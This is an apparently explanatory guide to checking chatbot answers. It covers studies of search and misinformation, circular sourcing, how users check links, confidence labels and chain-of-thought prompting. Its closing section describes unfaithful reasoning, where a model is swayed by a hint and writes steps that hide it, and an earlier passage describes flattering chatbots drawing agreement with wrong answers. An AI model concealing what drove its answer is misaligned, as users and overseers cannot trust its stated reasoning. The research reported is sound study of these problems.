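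| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New articles, same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1* |
| 3. As in 2, but three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As in 2, but about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0* |
| 5. New articles, separate groups, compulsory Google search | +10.7 | +15.0 |

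*\*Small enough to be due to chance.*

After searching, people became more willing to believe both true and false articles, and in experiments 2 to 4 belief rose more for the false ones. In experiment 2, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated a false article as false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

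The likely reason is the quality of the search results. In experiment 5, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results. At least one unreliable news site appeared for 38% of people who searched about a false article, compared with 15% for a true one. When at least a tenth of the results came from unreliable sites, people were more likely to believe the false article than people who had not searched. Discouragingly, searching made no detectable difference to belief in the false article even when all the results came from highly reliable sites. The researchers did not assign the search results at random, so other differences between these people may explain part of the gap in belief.

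Low-quality publishers often reuse one another's stories, which makes one false report look like several. If reliable outlets have not covered the story, a search may return little except these copies, which do not independently confirm it. Researchers call this shortage of reliable results a data void.

People's choice of search terms greatly affected how often they found unreliable sites. When they pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" in the United States. Searches that put "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that used "famine" without "engineered" never did. A chatbot user can guard against this by searching for the underlying fact in plain words instead of pasting in a sentence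 from the answer.

Searching can also make misleading content seem less credible. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after searching online, and the average credibility rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Aslett and colleagues prompted people to search but did not give them hours of practice in lateral reading, so their experiments are better evidence about how most people search than about what trained people can do.

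### Pages written by chatbots

Circular sourcing occurs when an answer and the page that seems to confirm it come from the same source. For example, someone might publish a chatbot's article about electric bicycles without checking its range figure, which is false. A search engine lists the page, and another user's chatbot retrieves it, repeats the figure and cites the page as support. The citation accurately reflects what the page says, and a second search may turn up more articles made the same way.

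By Goldman's test, a page written by a chatbot adds no support for a figure if the chatbot would have been just as likely to include the figure had it been false. The page's date can't settle whether it is independent, because a page older than the answer may be the answer's source. A page written with a different company's model may also contain the same mistake, because different models can share errors.

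Aslett and colleagues cannot show how common this is, because the site ratings in their fifth experiment date from August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. But low-quality publishers were already reusing one another's stories by then, and language models make rewritten copies cheaper to produce. Paywalls may make the problem worse. In *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)*, Caulfield argues that so much good information is now behind them that free searches have less of it to return.

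A missing author, a figure with no source or a sentence that closely matches the chatbot's wording should make a user suspicious. A page without these signs may still be circular, since language models write fluently and can supply a plausible reference. It is safer to trace the claim to a source produced with access to the facts, such as an official record, a data set, a test with a described method or a report based on interviews with witnesses. If the trail ends without such a source, the claim is still unconfirmed, however many other pages agree.

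### Does an AI fact-checker teach people to check?

A chatbot can also search for evidence and compare sources on the user's behalf. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested whether people learn anything from watching one do so. The chatbot, also called Althea, looks up earlier fact-checks, information about the source, and arguments for and against a claim. The researchers randomly assigned 640 Americans to three groups. The first received Althea's verdict with a summary of the evidence. The second explored the evidence step by step with Althea and gave their own views along the way. The third, a control group, read unrelated news.

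The researchers later recruited 321 more people, who checked the claims themselves with whatever websites and tools they liked. About ten days afterwards, everyone who returned judged five new claims without help. The table shows the average share of correct judgments.

| | Immediately | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Read unrelated news | 59% | 61% |
| Received Althea's verdict | 84% | 61% |
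| Explored evidence with Althea | 84% | 59% |
| Searched for themselves | 73% | 77% |

Althea helped people a great deal while they were using it, but ten days later they did no better on new claims than people who had only read unrelated news. Among those who returned, accuracy on the original claims had also fallen, from about 85% to 58% in both Althea groups. Because people were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that one session with Althea did not teach them to check claims for themselves. It doesn't show whether repeated use would.

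The advantage of searching for oneself is less certain. The participants who did this joined later instead of being randomly assigned alongside the others, and only 46% of them returned, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. If mostly weaker participants dropped out, the group's average would be too high. When Churina and colleagues removed enough top scorers to allow for the difference in return rates, the average fell to between 63% and 67%. This was still higher than in the other groups, but the difference could be due to chance. The group's accuracy also hardly changed over the ten days, so its members may have been better at the task from the start.

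The choice of claims also favoured Althea. Professional fact-checkers had already judged nearly all of them, so it could usually find a reliable verdict. When the researchers tested other tools on ten of the claims, ChatGPT got all ten right and Perplexity eight. Perplexity opened one answer by calling a claim that the Obamas had sold a house to an associate of Jeffrey Epstein "mostly true with some clarification", but concluded in its final sentence that they had not, so a user who read only the opening would have believed the rumour.

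## Whether people check sources, and whether it helps them

Cited pages and independent sources can only help people who look at them. Most chatbot users say they look at least some of the time, but researchers who record people's behavior find much less checking and very little use of the links that chatbots supply.

### Reported habits and recorded ones

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults in May 2025 who used a chatbot at least once a month. 947 of them said they verified answers some of the time, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and looking at what other people had written about the topic. People rarely compared several chatbots or asked a chatbot how confident it was.

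The 94.7% includes people who rarely check answers as well as people who almost always do. It also relies on respondents to remember how often they check and to report it honestly, even though many people feel they ought to check. On a five-point scale, respondents agreed only slightly that they often double-check answers (3.4), and were neutral about assuming that answers are accurate unless proven otherwise (3.1).

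Kim and colleagues recorded clicks on source links in their larger experiment. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and half came with three links. Participants had agreed not to search the web, so the links were their only outside evidence. Even so, 189 people (61%) never opened one. Another 45 opened at least one link for every answer that had links, and the remaining 74 opened links for only some of those answers. People opened a link for 26% of the answers that had them.

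People seem to check sources more often when they are being watched. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT on a video call while describing their thoughts aloud. They checked sources in 64% of the tasks where ChatGPT provided them. The researchers had also shown participants how to ask for sources, so being watched may not explain the whole difference.

Yazan and colleagues studied conditions closer to ordinary use. Each of their 199 participants saw six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer and working links from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Participants could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, press a button that opened a Google search, or go to any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the web addresses they visited.

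The researchers counted AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, separately from ordinary web pages. They found that 82 people visited ordinary pages for all six questions, 63 for none and 54 for some. Viewing a page of search results counted as a visit, so some of the 82 may have read little more than the headlines.

Only about 1% of the ordinary pages that people visited were ones the chatbot had linked to, or roughly 20 out of 2,000, judging by the average number of visits. Some people probably used the search button instead of the links, but the figure still seems at odds with the survey, in which reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common habits.

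Neither experiment proves that the survey respondents were exaggerating. Someone who ignores links about the population of Brazil may well open them when the question is about their own medicine, and 39% of the respondents named high stakes as a reason for checking. There is also a bias in the other direction, because most people who started Yazan and colleagues' survey gave up when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to make an effort.

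Having a chatbot may make people check less. Yazan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on medical questions in which people with access to an AI system looked things up less often and answered less accurately than people without one.

### Which answers people check

Users rarely have time to check every answer, so ideally they would check the ones most likely to be wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a link for 27% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues also detected no difference between right and wrong answers in how often people consulted other websites or AI tools.

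Who the person was mattered much more. Some people checked whatever the question, and others never did. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the chatbot another question, which gave them no independent evidence.

People see themselves as more selective than this. In written comments afterwards, 115 of the 199 participants said they checked only under certain conditions, and a common condition was that an answer sounded wrong. How an answer sounds is a poor guide to whether it is true when false answers are as fluent as true ones.

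Participants also rated how hard each question was for the chatbot. When they thought a question was hard for it, they were more likely to visit ordinary web pages and much more likely to reject the chatbot's answer. These doubts were associated with higher accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, lower accuracy when it was right, and slightly lower accuracy overall.

### Why people skip or postpone a check

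In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for tasks from their own work, such as finding or summarizing papers. The participants did not know the study was about verification. They had professional reasons to be careful, and nine said they did not trust language models.

Participants usually checked when something clashed with what they already knew. They also became suspicious when a summary used language that the original authors would not have used, or made a bold statement without a reference. People who know the subject can notice these cues more easily. When summarizing papers they had read before, participants checked selected points, but they often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers as they were.

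Six participants pointed out inaccuracies but carried on without checking them. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of a model but decided that this did not matter for her purpose, though she did check a point about the data set she needed to understand. This is a reasonable way to divide limited time, as long as the person can tell which errors matter.

Six participants, including the one who spotted the wrong model version, put off some checks until they needed the information for their own research, such as a paper or thesis. Visani Scozzi and colleagues worry that people may never reach that point and may meanwhile keep reasoning from a false claim. One successful check could also lead people to stop checking early. A participant who had received inaccurate quotations before looked up one quotation, found it in the paper and then accepted the next two without checking them.

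Those who did check ran into the problems one would expect from citation audits. One participant asked three times for sources and got invented references in a convincing academic format. Others found papers whose titles matched their question but whose contents did not support the answer. Searching a paper for the chatbot's wording often failed because the chatbot had paraphrased the paper. One person found the right passage only after shortening the search term from "mind perception theory" to "mind perception".

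Sixteen people are too few to show how common any of this is. The think-aloud method probably also misses many skipped checks, because people report the decisions they notice making, and accepting an answer may not feel like a decision.

People with less expertise checked even less. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, asked 20 people with no training in data visualization to make and interpret charts with ChatGPT. In 60 sessions, the researchers found three attempts to verify the data, mostly by asking ChatGPT which equations or methods it had used. They identified these attempts from what participants typed, so they could have missed someone who looked back at the data file without mentioning it.

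Of the 178 charts, 22 were unusable and another 20 were hard to learn anything from. Two participants received nearly identical line charts of film budgets and revenues that showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted yearly averages in one and yearly totals in the other.

Participants still rated their confidence in the output at 3.7 out of 5, and their intention to verify it at 2.9. Many trusted a chart because it looked clear or because ChatGPT had done what they asked, but neither is strong evidence that the numbers are right. The tasks were assigned and nothing depended on the results, so participants might be more careful with charts of their own finances.

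### What links do when nobody opens them

Links can affect people who never click them. Kim and colleagues randomly varied whether Theta's answers came with an explanation, links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, and how confident they were in the answer they submitted, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Confidence when Theta was right | Confidence when Theta was wrong |
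|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

People accepted wrong bare answers more often than correct ones because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer. The false answer to such a question tends to be more plausible than the true one.

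Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, as a useful check should. Most chatbots explain their answers by default, so the second and fourth rows are closest to ordinary use. In those rows, adding links raised acceptance of right answers by only 2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 6.

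Links made participants more confident in their own answers whether Theta was right or wrong. When a wrong answer came with links but no explanation, 68% of people still accepted it. Without an explanation, adding links also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 34% when Theta was right and from 65% to 47% when it was wrong.

Some people treated the presence of links as evidence that an answer was right. In their comments, participants described answers with links as more credible, and 29 people said they gave a different answer from Theta's when it supplied no links. This was a mistake in this experiment, because the researchers had attached links to right and wrong answers equally often. Outside the experiment, links could be some evidence that an answer is right if a chatbot finds sources more easily for true claims than for false ones, but the experiment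 cannot measure this.

People were somewhat less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, as in the example about Brazil's population. They accepted 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations and 73% of those with no explanation. A contradiction therefore did little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

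Warren and colleagues ran a much larger test of labels, in which 5,151 American chatbot users saw a screenshot of one short exchange about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. Each screenshot had either source icons, a label or percentage for the chatbot's confidence, source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, or none of these.

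The labels made little difference. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers with source icons averaged 3.79 and answers with a confidence percentage averaged 3.66, a gap that could be due to chance. People trusted answers with source icons or simple "high" or "low" confidence labels slightly more than answers with percentages, but not detectably more than answers with no label. Answers labelled as high-confidence were rated 3.77 for accuracy, and low-confidence ones 3.62.

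Participants were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63, even though the wrong medical answer recommended a starting dose five times too high. They saw screenshots and couldn't click anything, so they had to rely on their own knowledge and how the answer looked.

The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was correct and asked about trust again. The labels no longer had an effect, and trust now depended mainly on whether the chatbot had been right. This is unsurprising, because people who know whether an answer is correct don't need a label to help them judge it. Their initial trust is more worrying, because it depended little on accuracy. In ordinary use, nobody tells users whether the answer is correct, so they may act on that first impression.

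People may also read more into a label than it means. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that came from the source. One participant thought high confidence meant the chatbot had double-checked its answer, so she would not need to. Another felt a link made it look as if the chatbot had really done research.

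### What opening other pages adds

Yazan and colleagues examined whether people who visited more pages gave more correct answers. The table converts their estimates to odds ratios. A figure of 1.7 means that people whose number of visits was one standard deviation higher had 1.7 times the odds of answering correctly, after adjusting for differences such as trust in chatbots.

| Pages visited | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | All questions |
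|---|---|---|---|
| Other AI tools | 1.7 | 1.1* | 1.2 |
| Ordinary web pages | 0.9* | 1.1* | 1.0* |

*\*Small enough a difference from 1 to be due to chance.*

Yazan and colleagues suggest on this basis that consulting other AI tools can be a good way to verify an answer, but the evidence for this is weak. They detected a benefit only when the first chatbot was already right, which is when the user least needs a warning. The difference between the 1.7 and the 1.1 could be due to chance, so the experiment also doesn't establish that a second tool doesn't help when the first is wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that chatbots tend to get wrong, and a second tool may often have repeated the first one's mistake.

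The result is also a correlation, and a further analysis makes it less likely that using other AI tools caused the higher accuracy. Participants who used these tools more than others did were more accurate overall, but individual participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used the tools more than usual. If using the tools improved accuracy, we would expect a difference there too. Perhaps people who habitually consult several tools are also better at weighing what they read.

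Ordinary web pages did not help at all, partly because of the choice of questions. For each one, the researchers had the chatbot give the most common misleading answer in the search results, so a quick search could easily turn up the same error. For example, the chatbot might answer that Venezuela has the second-highest plant biodiversity in South America. Wikipedia's list of the most biodiverse countries also put Venezuela ahead of Colombia, the correct answer.

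Participants may also have stopped checking too soon. Many chose their answers by looking for agreement between sources, and they saw the chatbot's answer first. Yazan and colleagues think that one page agreeing with it was often enough for them to stop. Page visits may also look less useful than they are, because people probably open more pages when they are stuck.

Although participants were free to search, their accuracy depended most on whether the chatbot was right. Their odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when it was right as when it was wrong.

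When the chatbot was wrong, people familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" did better. They did not check more often than others, so they may have been better at judging what they found. This would fit with the lateral reading trials, which teach people to evaluate sources as well as consult more of them.

A chatbot's friendliness may also make people more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. Half of the participants had a version that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" When it was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice those of participants with the neutral version. The estimated effect was nearly as large when it was right, but fell just short of statistical significance. Friendliness did not detectably change how often participants checked.

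The results on opening sources were more encouraging in Kim and colleagues' experiment, partly because the sources were better. The links were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate. The next table combines answers with and without explanations. Its last column shows the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones, the same ratio Bo and colleagues calculated for their estimation task.

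| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links shown | 73% | 81% | 0.90 |
| Links shown, none opened | 75% | 76% | 0.99 |
| Links shown, at least one opened | 82% | 63% | 1.30 |

People who opened no links accepted right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. Those who opened a link accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. They also took about twice as long per question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1.

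Participants chose whether to click, so the last two rows largely compare different people. Those who click may be more careful in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit of clicking. There is still good reason to think the linked pages helped. People who were randomly shown links were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Links appeared equally often with both, so people could not use the presence of links to decide which answers to reject. The improvement most likely came from what some of them read on the linked pages. In their comments, 45 people said they departed from Theta's answer because a source contradicted it.

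Participants who opened a link still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the pages tended to be accurate. They may not have found the relevant passage, or they may have believed the chatbot over it.

Audits have found weaker citations in real answers, and clicking on one would often lead to a page that doesn't settle the question. People may then take the bad link as a warning, as the six-person pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park suggested, but this would also lead them to reject some true answers with poor citations.

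## Asking the model to reason step by step

Sources can't settle some questions, such as how much tax a particular user owes or whether a spreadsheet formula does what its author wants. For these, the user can ask the chatbot to write out its reasoning so that they can check the steps. Asking for steps may also make the answer more accurate, though this gain has shrunk because most models now write them out anyway. How useful the steps are to a reader depends mainly on the kind of question.

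### Why written steps help

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. If it answers a long problem immediately, it has to do the whole calculation within that limit. Writing the steps first splits the calculation into several shorter ones, because the model can use each result it has written to predict the next.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. Someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, and wants to add it to 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. While pouring, they spill one litre of the orange drink. How much water is in the remaining 24 litres?

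1. Orange drink left: 10 − 1 = 9 litres
2. Water in the orange drink: 9 × 2/3 = 6 litres
3. Water in the pineapple drink: 15 × 3/5 = 9 litres
4. Total water: 6 + 9 = 15 litres

By the fourth line, the model only has to add two numbers that are already in the text.

In a 2022 test, the content of a model's reasoning steps seemed to matter more than their length. Wei and colleagues gave grade-school word problems to LaMDA 137B, an early Google model. It solved 6.5% when it answered directly, 14.3% when it wrote its reasoning first, and 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning.

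Newer models can benefit even from meaningless text. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a set of hard factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. The model's real reasoning helped more, but the filler result suggests that some useful computation doesn't appear in the text. A rationale may therefore be an incomplete or misleading account of how the model reached its answer, a problem discussed in the next section.

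### Finding the wrong step

Pushkin and colleagues also gave the drinks problem to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The model stated its answer before showing its working.

| What Llama wrote | Check |
|---|---|
| Answer: 16 litres | No working yet |
| Water in the orange drink: 2/3 × 9 = 6 litres | Right; the 9 already allows for the spill |
| Water in the pineapple drink: 3/5 × 15 = 9 litres | Right |
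| Total: 6 + 9 = 15 litres | Right, and this is the correct answer |
| Minus the spilled litre: 15 − 1 = 14 litres | Wrong; this subtracts the spill twice |

Llama then went through several more muddled calculations and returned to 16. A user would not find the mistake in the last row with a calculator, because 15 − 1 is 14. The user also has to check where each number came from and whether the operation makes sense. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model was asked how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. It multiplied 4 by 6 to get 24. The wire is 48 inches long, so the answer is 8.

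A missing step is harder to notice. Wei and colleagues describe a grocery order with a $40 bill, a 25% fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip. One model added the fee to get $50, added the delivery charge to get $53, and left out the tip. Every line is correct, but the total should be $57. A user can catch this by ticking off each number in the question that the solution uses.

Faulty reasoning can also lead to a right answer. In one problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the task is to find how many remain. The model calculated that 12 went swimming and 12 went into the cave, then gave 12 as the answer without subtracting either number from 36.

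Lucky right answers seem to be rare when the model has to produce a number itself. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's solutions with right answers and found only one or two that used faulty reasoning. They also read 50 with wrong answers, and all contained errors. In 46% the error was minor, such as a slip in arithmetic or one missing step, while the rest reflected a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent. For this kind of problem, a reader who can spot errors and finds none has strong evidence that the answer is right. Lucky answers were much more common on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, where a guess often succeeds.

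### What kind of reasoning is on the screen

Reasoning text can come from different stages of the process, and a user can't always tell which from its appearance.

| What the user is reading | When the model wrote it | What to keep in mind |
|---|---|---|
| A rationale requested before the answer | Earlier in the same reply | The steps can influence the answer |
| A justification requested after the answer | Once the answer was already in the text | It can't have influenced that answer, but it may expose a mistake |
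| A reasoning model's own reasoning text | Before the reply | It may be long and include answers that the model later drops |
| A provider's summary of that text | Not part of the original reasoning | It may leave out the step that went wrong |

Wei and colleagues tested how much the order of reasoning and answer matters. When LaMDA gave its answer before its reasoning, it solved 6.1% of the word problems, no better than with no reasoning. On a task of joining the last letters of two words, such as "ya" for "Lady Gaga", it scored 77.5% with the reasoning first, 5.8% with no reasoning and 0% with the reasoning last. A user who hopes reasoning will improve the answer should therefore ask for the steps first.

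This order is harder to control with reasoning models. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, models such as GPT-5.5 produce internal reasoning tokens before they reply. Even if the reply gives the requested steps before the answer, the model may already have reached that answer in text the user hasn't seen, which would make the steps closer to a justification.

OpenAI hides most of this internal text from users. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's hosted models do not offer the raw reasoning "for the time being", although gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run, does return it. Developers can request a summary instead. Vercel, a company that sells access to many models, describes this option in a guide that uses GPT-6 Astra as its example. The guides are for developers, but they suggest that any reasoning shown in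 ChatGPT is a summary. Some other models show the full text. Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, puts it between two markers before the reply.

A summary of the model's reasoning may leave out steps the model took or mistakes it made. To check a calculation, it is better to ask for a full worked solution in the reply and check that.

### Which questions suit the check

If every step of a calculation is correct and none is missing, the answer is correct, however the model arrived at it. The same is true of a logical deduction from premises that the user accepts. Code is even easier to test, because the user can run it on a case with a known result. In all three cases, the user can check each step without relying on the model.

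A recalled fact, such as the year of someone's birth, has no reasoning steps to check. A rationale for it can only add more claims that the user has to look up too. Many questions require both recalled facts and reasoning. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a pear would sink in water. The rationale is that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre, which is less than that of water, so it would float. Anyone who knows the density of water can check the comparison by reading it, but the figure for the pear needs a source.

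The added claims carry some information about the answer. Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash to each of 2,000 factual questions, then used a model with web search to check the facts in Gemini's reasoning. They left out statements that gave away the answer. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

| Facts in the reasoning | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
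|---|---|---|
| All true | 41% | 71% |
| At least one false | 26% | 32% |

Part of the gap arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared replies to the same question. A false fact in the reasoning is therefore a sign that the answer may be wrong. But even when all the supporting facts were true, 59% of replies on SimpleQA-Verified gave a wrong answer. Looking up several supporting facts also usually takes longer than looking up the answer itself.

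Reasoning can still help a model recall a fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got the right one when it first listed the kings in order. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored. If a model never learned a fact, as may be the case with Kalai's birthday, more reasoning is unlikely to help much.

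Prompting a model to reason helps most on the same kinds of question that suit checking. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. On average, chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. In the researchers' own tests on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

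Sprague and colleagues also found that models did even better when they only set up a problem and separate software solved it. Likewise, redoing important arithmetic with a calculator or spreadsheet is more reliable than checking it by eye. However, *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024) reports that written reasoning lowers accuracy on a few kinds of task, including visual recognition and sorting items by patterns that have exceptions.

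### How much the request still helps

Chain-of-thought prompting became famous for very large gains. Wei and colleagues raised the score of PaLM 540B, then Google's largest model, from 17.9% to 56.9% on grade-school word problems by putting eight worked examples in the prompt. A later paper by Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step." Even in 2022, the gains depended on the model and the problem. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with the technique, and it helped little or not at all on problems that needed only one operation.

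Later tests of the phrase have mostly found much smaller effects. The table's results for the first three models come from Pushkin and colleagues. The results for GPT-5.2, the only reasoning model in the table, come from Ma and Hewitt's *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Questions | Without the phrase | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Grade-school maths | 67.3% | 81.4% |
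| Mathstral 7B | Grade-school maths | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Grade-school maths | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Competition maths | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | Trivia | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Real Google queries | 57.0% | 58.1% |

Llama gained the most from the phrase asking for step-by-step reasoning, and it was also the model that sometimes gave its answer before any working. Mathstral and Qwen already tended to write out their steps, so the phrase made less difference. Ma and Hewitt also tested three smaller reasoning models, which all did slightly worse on competition maths with the phrase. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) found no significant benefit from the phrase, and the largest gain for any model on any benchmark was 2.8 points.

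Meincke, Mollick and colleagues reported in 2025 that chain-of-thought prompting was becoming less valuable, after asking each question 25 times per condition. The technique still helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but made a negligible difference to reasoning models, according to a summary of the report in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026).

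To find out what written reasoning adds, researchers compare it with a direct answer, which they usually get by asking for the answer alone. Ariel and colleagues found that many models reason in writing anyway, which complicates the comparison. They tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with any switchable reasoning mode turned off. When asked for just the final answer, the models wrote more than 16 tokens, or a few words, for 43% of the maths questions. About two-thirds of these longer replies included at least one real reasoning step.

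The researchers therefore also forced direct answers by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cutting the reply off after at most a few more words. The next table shows the accuracy of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, on 100 questions from each benchmark, again with its reasoning mode off.

| Questions | Answer forced | Only the answer requested | Steps requested |
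|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 90.2% | 94.9% | 96.3% |
| Competition maths | 83.9% | 95.5% | 98.9% |
| Logic and language | 75.9% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Combining facts from given passages | 63.9% | 63.5% | 66.0% |

On a larger set of 398 competition problems, asking the model for steps raised accuracy by 2.7 points over asking for only the answer, and by 16.0 points over forcing it to answer with almost no room for working. The 16.0-point difference estimates how much the model gains from writing out its working. Asking for steps instead of only the answer gained much less, probably because the model already wrote a long reply to 79% of the requests for only the answer. If only the other 21% had room to improve, the expected gain would be 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that the researchers measured.

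The smaller figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to add "think step by step" to a question, and it is probably still too high. Most people don't ask for only the answer. When Ariel and colleagues gave no instruction about showing working, the 29 open-weight models wrote long replies to almost every grade-school problem. Qwen4-Max also had its reasoning mode off, but users can no longer turn reasoning off in the flagship models of three leading developers.

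One reason not to suppress the steps is that doing so can lower accuracy. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) told models to give the final answer directly without any reasoning. Across five models with their reasoning modes off, average accuracy fell by about 15 points on maths problems with open-ended answers, but changed much less on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. A model that reasons privately before replying would probably lose less accuracy, but the user would have no steps to check.

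Asking for steps can be useful even when it doesn't improve accuracy, if the model would otherwise give only an answer without working. This is more likely with some forms of question than others. Lei and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the same maths questions in different forms, with its reasoning mode off and no instruction to be brief. The model gave only an answer to 62.5% of the yes/no versions, 10.5% of the multiple-choice versions and none of the open-ended ones. A user who wants to check a calculation is therefore more likely to see the working, even without requesting it, by asking "What is the area?" instead of "Is the area 50?"

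## When the written reasoning is not what produced the answer

A worked solution sometimes records how the model reached its answer, but a model can also settle on an answer for some other reason and write steps that lead to it. Even researchers often overlook this difference. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning, 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 on medical AI.

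### Valid, readable and faithful

A rationale is valid if its steps are correct and lead to its answer, and readable if a person can follow it. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked a model what share of an invented people own at least four televisions, if 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2% from a list of options. Now suppose the user had added "I'm fairly sure it's 7.2%", and the model would have picked that option whatever its calculation showed. The same written reasoning would still be valid, but it would be unfaithful because it leaves out the remark that decided the answer.

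Lanham and colleagues also produced an opposite case, in which the written steps did help to produce the answer. They changed 24% to 20% in the model's text and let it continue. The model worked out 20% of 30%, got 6%, and chose 4.67% from the list, although the correct 7.2% was slightly closer. Because the altered number changed the answer, the rationale was faithful in that respect, even though it was wrong.

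Faithfulness is a poor stand-in for accuracy. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) estimated how much each step and answer depended on earlier text other than the steps that logically support it. On mathematical and multi-step questions, this kind of unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. It tended to be higher when the model was less certain of its answer.

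### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test of faithfulness in 2023. According to the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in a feature that swayed the answer, and the reasoning never mentioned that feature. In later versions, the test usually has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
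2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. See whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changed the answer but the reasoning gives only other grounds for it, the rationale has left out something that mattered.

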